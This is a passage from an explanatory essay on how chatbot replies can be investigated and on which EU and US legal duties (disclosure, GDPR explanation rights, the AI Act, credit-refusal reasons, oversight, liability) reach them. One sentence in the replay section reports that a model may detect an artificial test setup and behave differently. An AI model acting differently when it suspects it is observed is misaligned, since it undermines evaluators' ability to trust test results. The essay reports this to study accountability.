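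If adding a fact changes what the model does, that fact causally influences its behaviour. The direct questions instead test whether the model can recognise a problem when someone points it out. A model can pass that test and still fail to act on the problem during a task, so an investigator who only asks questions may blame a lack of information when the model had all it needed.

Anthropic, which developed the model, ran a separate inquiry. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions the same basic technique, resampling the model with targeted changes, and also inspecting the model's internal state.

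The airline's investigator could restore the March conversation and run it 200 times. Suppose the chatbot answers yes in 120 runs. When she removes a friend's remark from the passenger's message, it answers yes in 117, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When she changes the refund page to state explicitly that bereavement fares are excluded, it answers yes in 6. This tells her which page to rewrite, though not what happened inside the network. With a pattern-based chatbot that makes no random choices, one run per change would be enough.

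Replays also have weaknesses. A model may detect that the situation is artificial and behave differently, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their study. A summary omits details of the original run that may have mattered. Replays also require access to the original model, and an airline that rents one may find that the vendor retired the March version in June.

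### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Laws on AI transparency mostly do not cover how a chatbot produced a reply. The European Union's AI Act, the main law of this kind, has required since 2 August 2026 that chatbots make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, stresses that this duty, set out in Article 50, applies whatever the system's risk class. The duty falls on the *provider*, which includes an airline that has a chatbot built and offers it under its own name.

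The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they indicate how authorities are likely to apply the duty. Under them, it is not enough to bury a notice in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant", or state only that the system uses large language models.

The guidelines also nearly distinguish chatbots by how they work. They exclude "rule-based quick message answers", which don't meet the Act's definition of an AI system, so a simple pattern-based chatbot probably doesn't have to identify itself, but a neural generator does. Retrieval-based chatbots are harder to place. The guidelines cover customer-support chatbots but exclude AI search that retrieves information without generating or changing it, and a chatbot that answers customers only with stored sentences fits both descriptions.

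When a product mixes generated replies with text that people prepared, the guidelines require disclosure for the generated replies. An airline that started using a rephraser on its fixed templates could therefore take on a new duty to disclose. An upgrade like Tessa's would create the same duty in the EU today.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text in a form that software can detect. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

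The Commission expects that telling people they are talking to an AI system will help them judge how far to trust it. This may be true, but Moffatt would have learned nothing new from it, since both sides accepted that no employee was writing the replies. A passenger who is told this still has to find the policy to check whether the chatbot's answer is right.

### Explaining a decision

European law requires much more when a machine makes a decision about someone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract, but it must then let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information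 about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025, in a case about a woman identified as CK. An Austrian mobile operator had refused her a contract at €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the judgment, reproduced by the legal database BAILII, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

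A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

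According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the Court of Justice instead required the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied". A complicated formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, summarises the test as whether the person can understand which of her personal data the company used in the decision, and how. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

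The words "actually applied" matter most for comparing chatbots. With them, the Court in effect requires a faithful explanation rather than one that merely sounds right, but it doesn't require a readable model. A lender using a neural network could comply by reliably showing which changes to an applicant's data would have reversed the refusal.

Most chatbot replies fall outside these rules because they give information rather than make decisions. The passenger would have a better argument if the airline's chatbot itself accepted or refused claims. She would still have to show that losing the reduction affected her significantly. She might not succeed, but the Austrian dispute suggests that a small monthly sum doesn't rule out a significant effect. Having an employee make the final decision may not remove the duty. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that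 producing a score already counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

For ordinary replies, Article 15 still entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which normally includes a stored conversation that the airline can link to them. A passenger who took no screenshot can therefore ask for the transcript, though it won't show why the chatbot gave that reply.

The AI Act adds a right to explanation in Article 86. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* summarises it as a right to clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person took part. High-risk uses include assessing job applicants and creditworthiness, but not telling passengers about fares.

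The Act's amended timetable, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 and doesn't list Article 86, which contains this right, among the exceptions. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk are postponed until 2 December 2027. Article 86 therefore seems to be formally in force already, but to have little to apply to until then.

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit to a consumer must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. A lender can cite too many recent late payments, for example, but not just a failure to reach its minimum score. The official commentary also requires the reasons to be faithful, meaning that they must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.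 The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

A bank's chatbot can trigger a duty to explain if it evaluates a customer's income and tells her that she doesn't qualify for a loan, because the bank may have treated her question as an application and refused it. The bank would then owe her the true reasons, and it couldn't rely on whatever the chatbot writes when she asks why. If the chatbot only describes the bank's loans, the customer has not applied for anything.

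### Enabling human oversight

Other duties concern the people who run a system. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, disregard its output, and stop it.

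These articles do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites late technical standards, delays in setting up national authorities, and a heavier burden on companies than expected.

People can oversee a chatbot without a full explanation of how it works. An employee who checks each proposed promise of money against the policy can stop a false one without knowing what produced it. But she can get used to approving replies, and Article 14 specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. No one can read a million conversations as they happen, but the airline could have a program hold every reply that mentions both "bereavement" and a deadline until the employee has read it.

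### Which duties reach an ordinary reply

| Duty | Source | Applies from | Does it reach a reply about bereavement fares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the user is talking to a machine | AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Yes, if the chatbot is an AI system under the Act |
| Mark generated text | AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Yes, if a generator wrote it |
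| Provide a copy of personal data | GDPR, Article 15 | 2018 | Usually, if the airline kept the conversation |
| Explain an automated decision | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | 2018 | Only if the chatbot decides the claim and the effect is significant |
| Explain AI's role in a high-risk decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Formally 2 August 2026, in practice probably 2 December 2027 | No |
| Give reasons for refusing credit | US credit law | 1970s | No |
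| Inform the organisations using a system and enable oversight | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |

So if the airline's chatbot gives a passenger in Vienna false information, these laws entitle her to know that she was talking to a machine and probably to see the transcript, but they do not require the airline to explain why the chatbot gave that answer. For compensation, she has to rely on general rules about misleading statements, as Moffatt did.

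### Do legal trends disfavour black boxes?

Wahde and Virgolin wrote in 2021 that "prevailing (and rising) legal trends" did not favour black boxes. They based this on the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act and the right to an explanation in the EU.

The American half of the prediction has not come true so far, because Congress has not passed the bill. Even if passed, the bill would have required companies to assess the effects of their automated systems, but not to build readable ones.

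The European half has held up better. In 2021 scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling largely settled this in favour of the people affected, and Article 86 will extend the right to more decisions. A company that must report the procedure "actually applied" takes a risk if it can't find out what that procedure was. For credit and similar decisions, Wahde and Virgolin were right about where the law was heading, though the postponement in 2026 shows that its progress isn't steady.

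For chatbots, the prediction was mostly wrong. Article 50 requires slightly more of companies that use neural generators than of those that use simple rule-based programs, but a label and a watermark are enough to comply, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone to go back to AIML. Even a lender can use a black box for conversation if a readable procedure makes the decision. The law therefore gives companies a reason to separate conversation from decision-making, which is close to what Wahde and Virgolin recommend in their design principles, but not to give up neural generators.

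### Accountability without an explanation

Accountability may not need explanations. Doshi-Velez and colleagues count statistical evidence and mathematical guarantees among the alternatives to explanation. Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. On this view, the airline should test its chatbot, keep logs and pay for its mistakes, but nobody needs to understand what the network does inside.

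Moffatt's case supports this view, since the passenger was paid even though nobody explained how the chatbot worked. Product liability law is moving the same way. A 2024 EU directive, which covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, lets courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove one. The manufacturer then has to disprove the defect. The directive covers injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, so it might help someone harmed by a chatbot like Tessa, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

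Liability also gives a company a reason to find out what caused a harmful reply, even if nobody prescribes how. An airline that pays for every false promise its chatbot makes may decide on its own that a scripted chatbot is cheaper than one that generates its replies freely.

Testing has a limit that a little arithmetic makes clear. Suppose the airline asks its chatbot n questions and sees no false promise. If the true rate of false promises is p, the probability of such a clean result is `(1 − p)^n`. Setting this to 5% gives

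`p ≈ 3 / n`

After 3,000 tests without a false promise, the airline can be fairly confident that the chatbot makes one in fewer than 0.1% of answers. With a million such questions a year, that still allows up to 1,000 false promises. The estimate also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones customers ask, and that nobody changes the chatbot afterwards. Unlike a medicine, Tessa was upgraded without notice. With a written flow, an employee can read both possible answers instead of estimating an error rate.

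Liability works only if someone notices the harm. Moffatt noticed because the airline refused to pay. If a chatbot wrongly tells people that they can't claim, most will give up, and no tribunal will hear of the error. Someone could find the pattern in the airline's logs, but only by comparing them with the policy. Compensation is also a poor substitute for prevention when a reply makes an illness worse.

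CK's case shows another gap. A credit agency could be right about 99% of customers, keep perfect logs and pay whenever it lost a lawsuit, yet one customer could still be refused because of an error in her file. Tests of average accuracy won't reveal that error, and she has no published policy to check the answer against, as the airline's passenger did. She needs a true account of which data counted against her.
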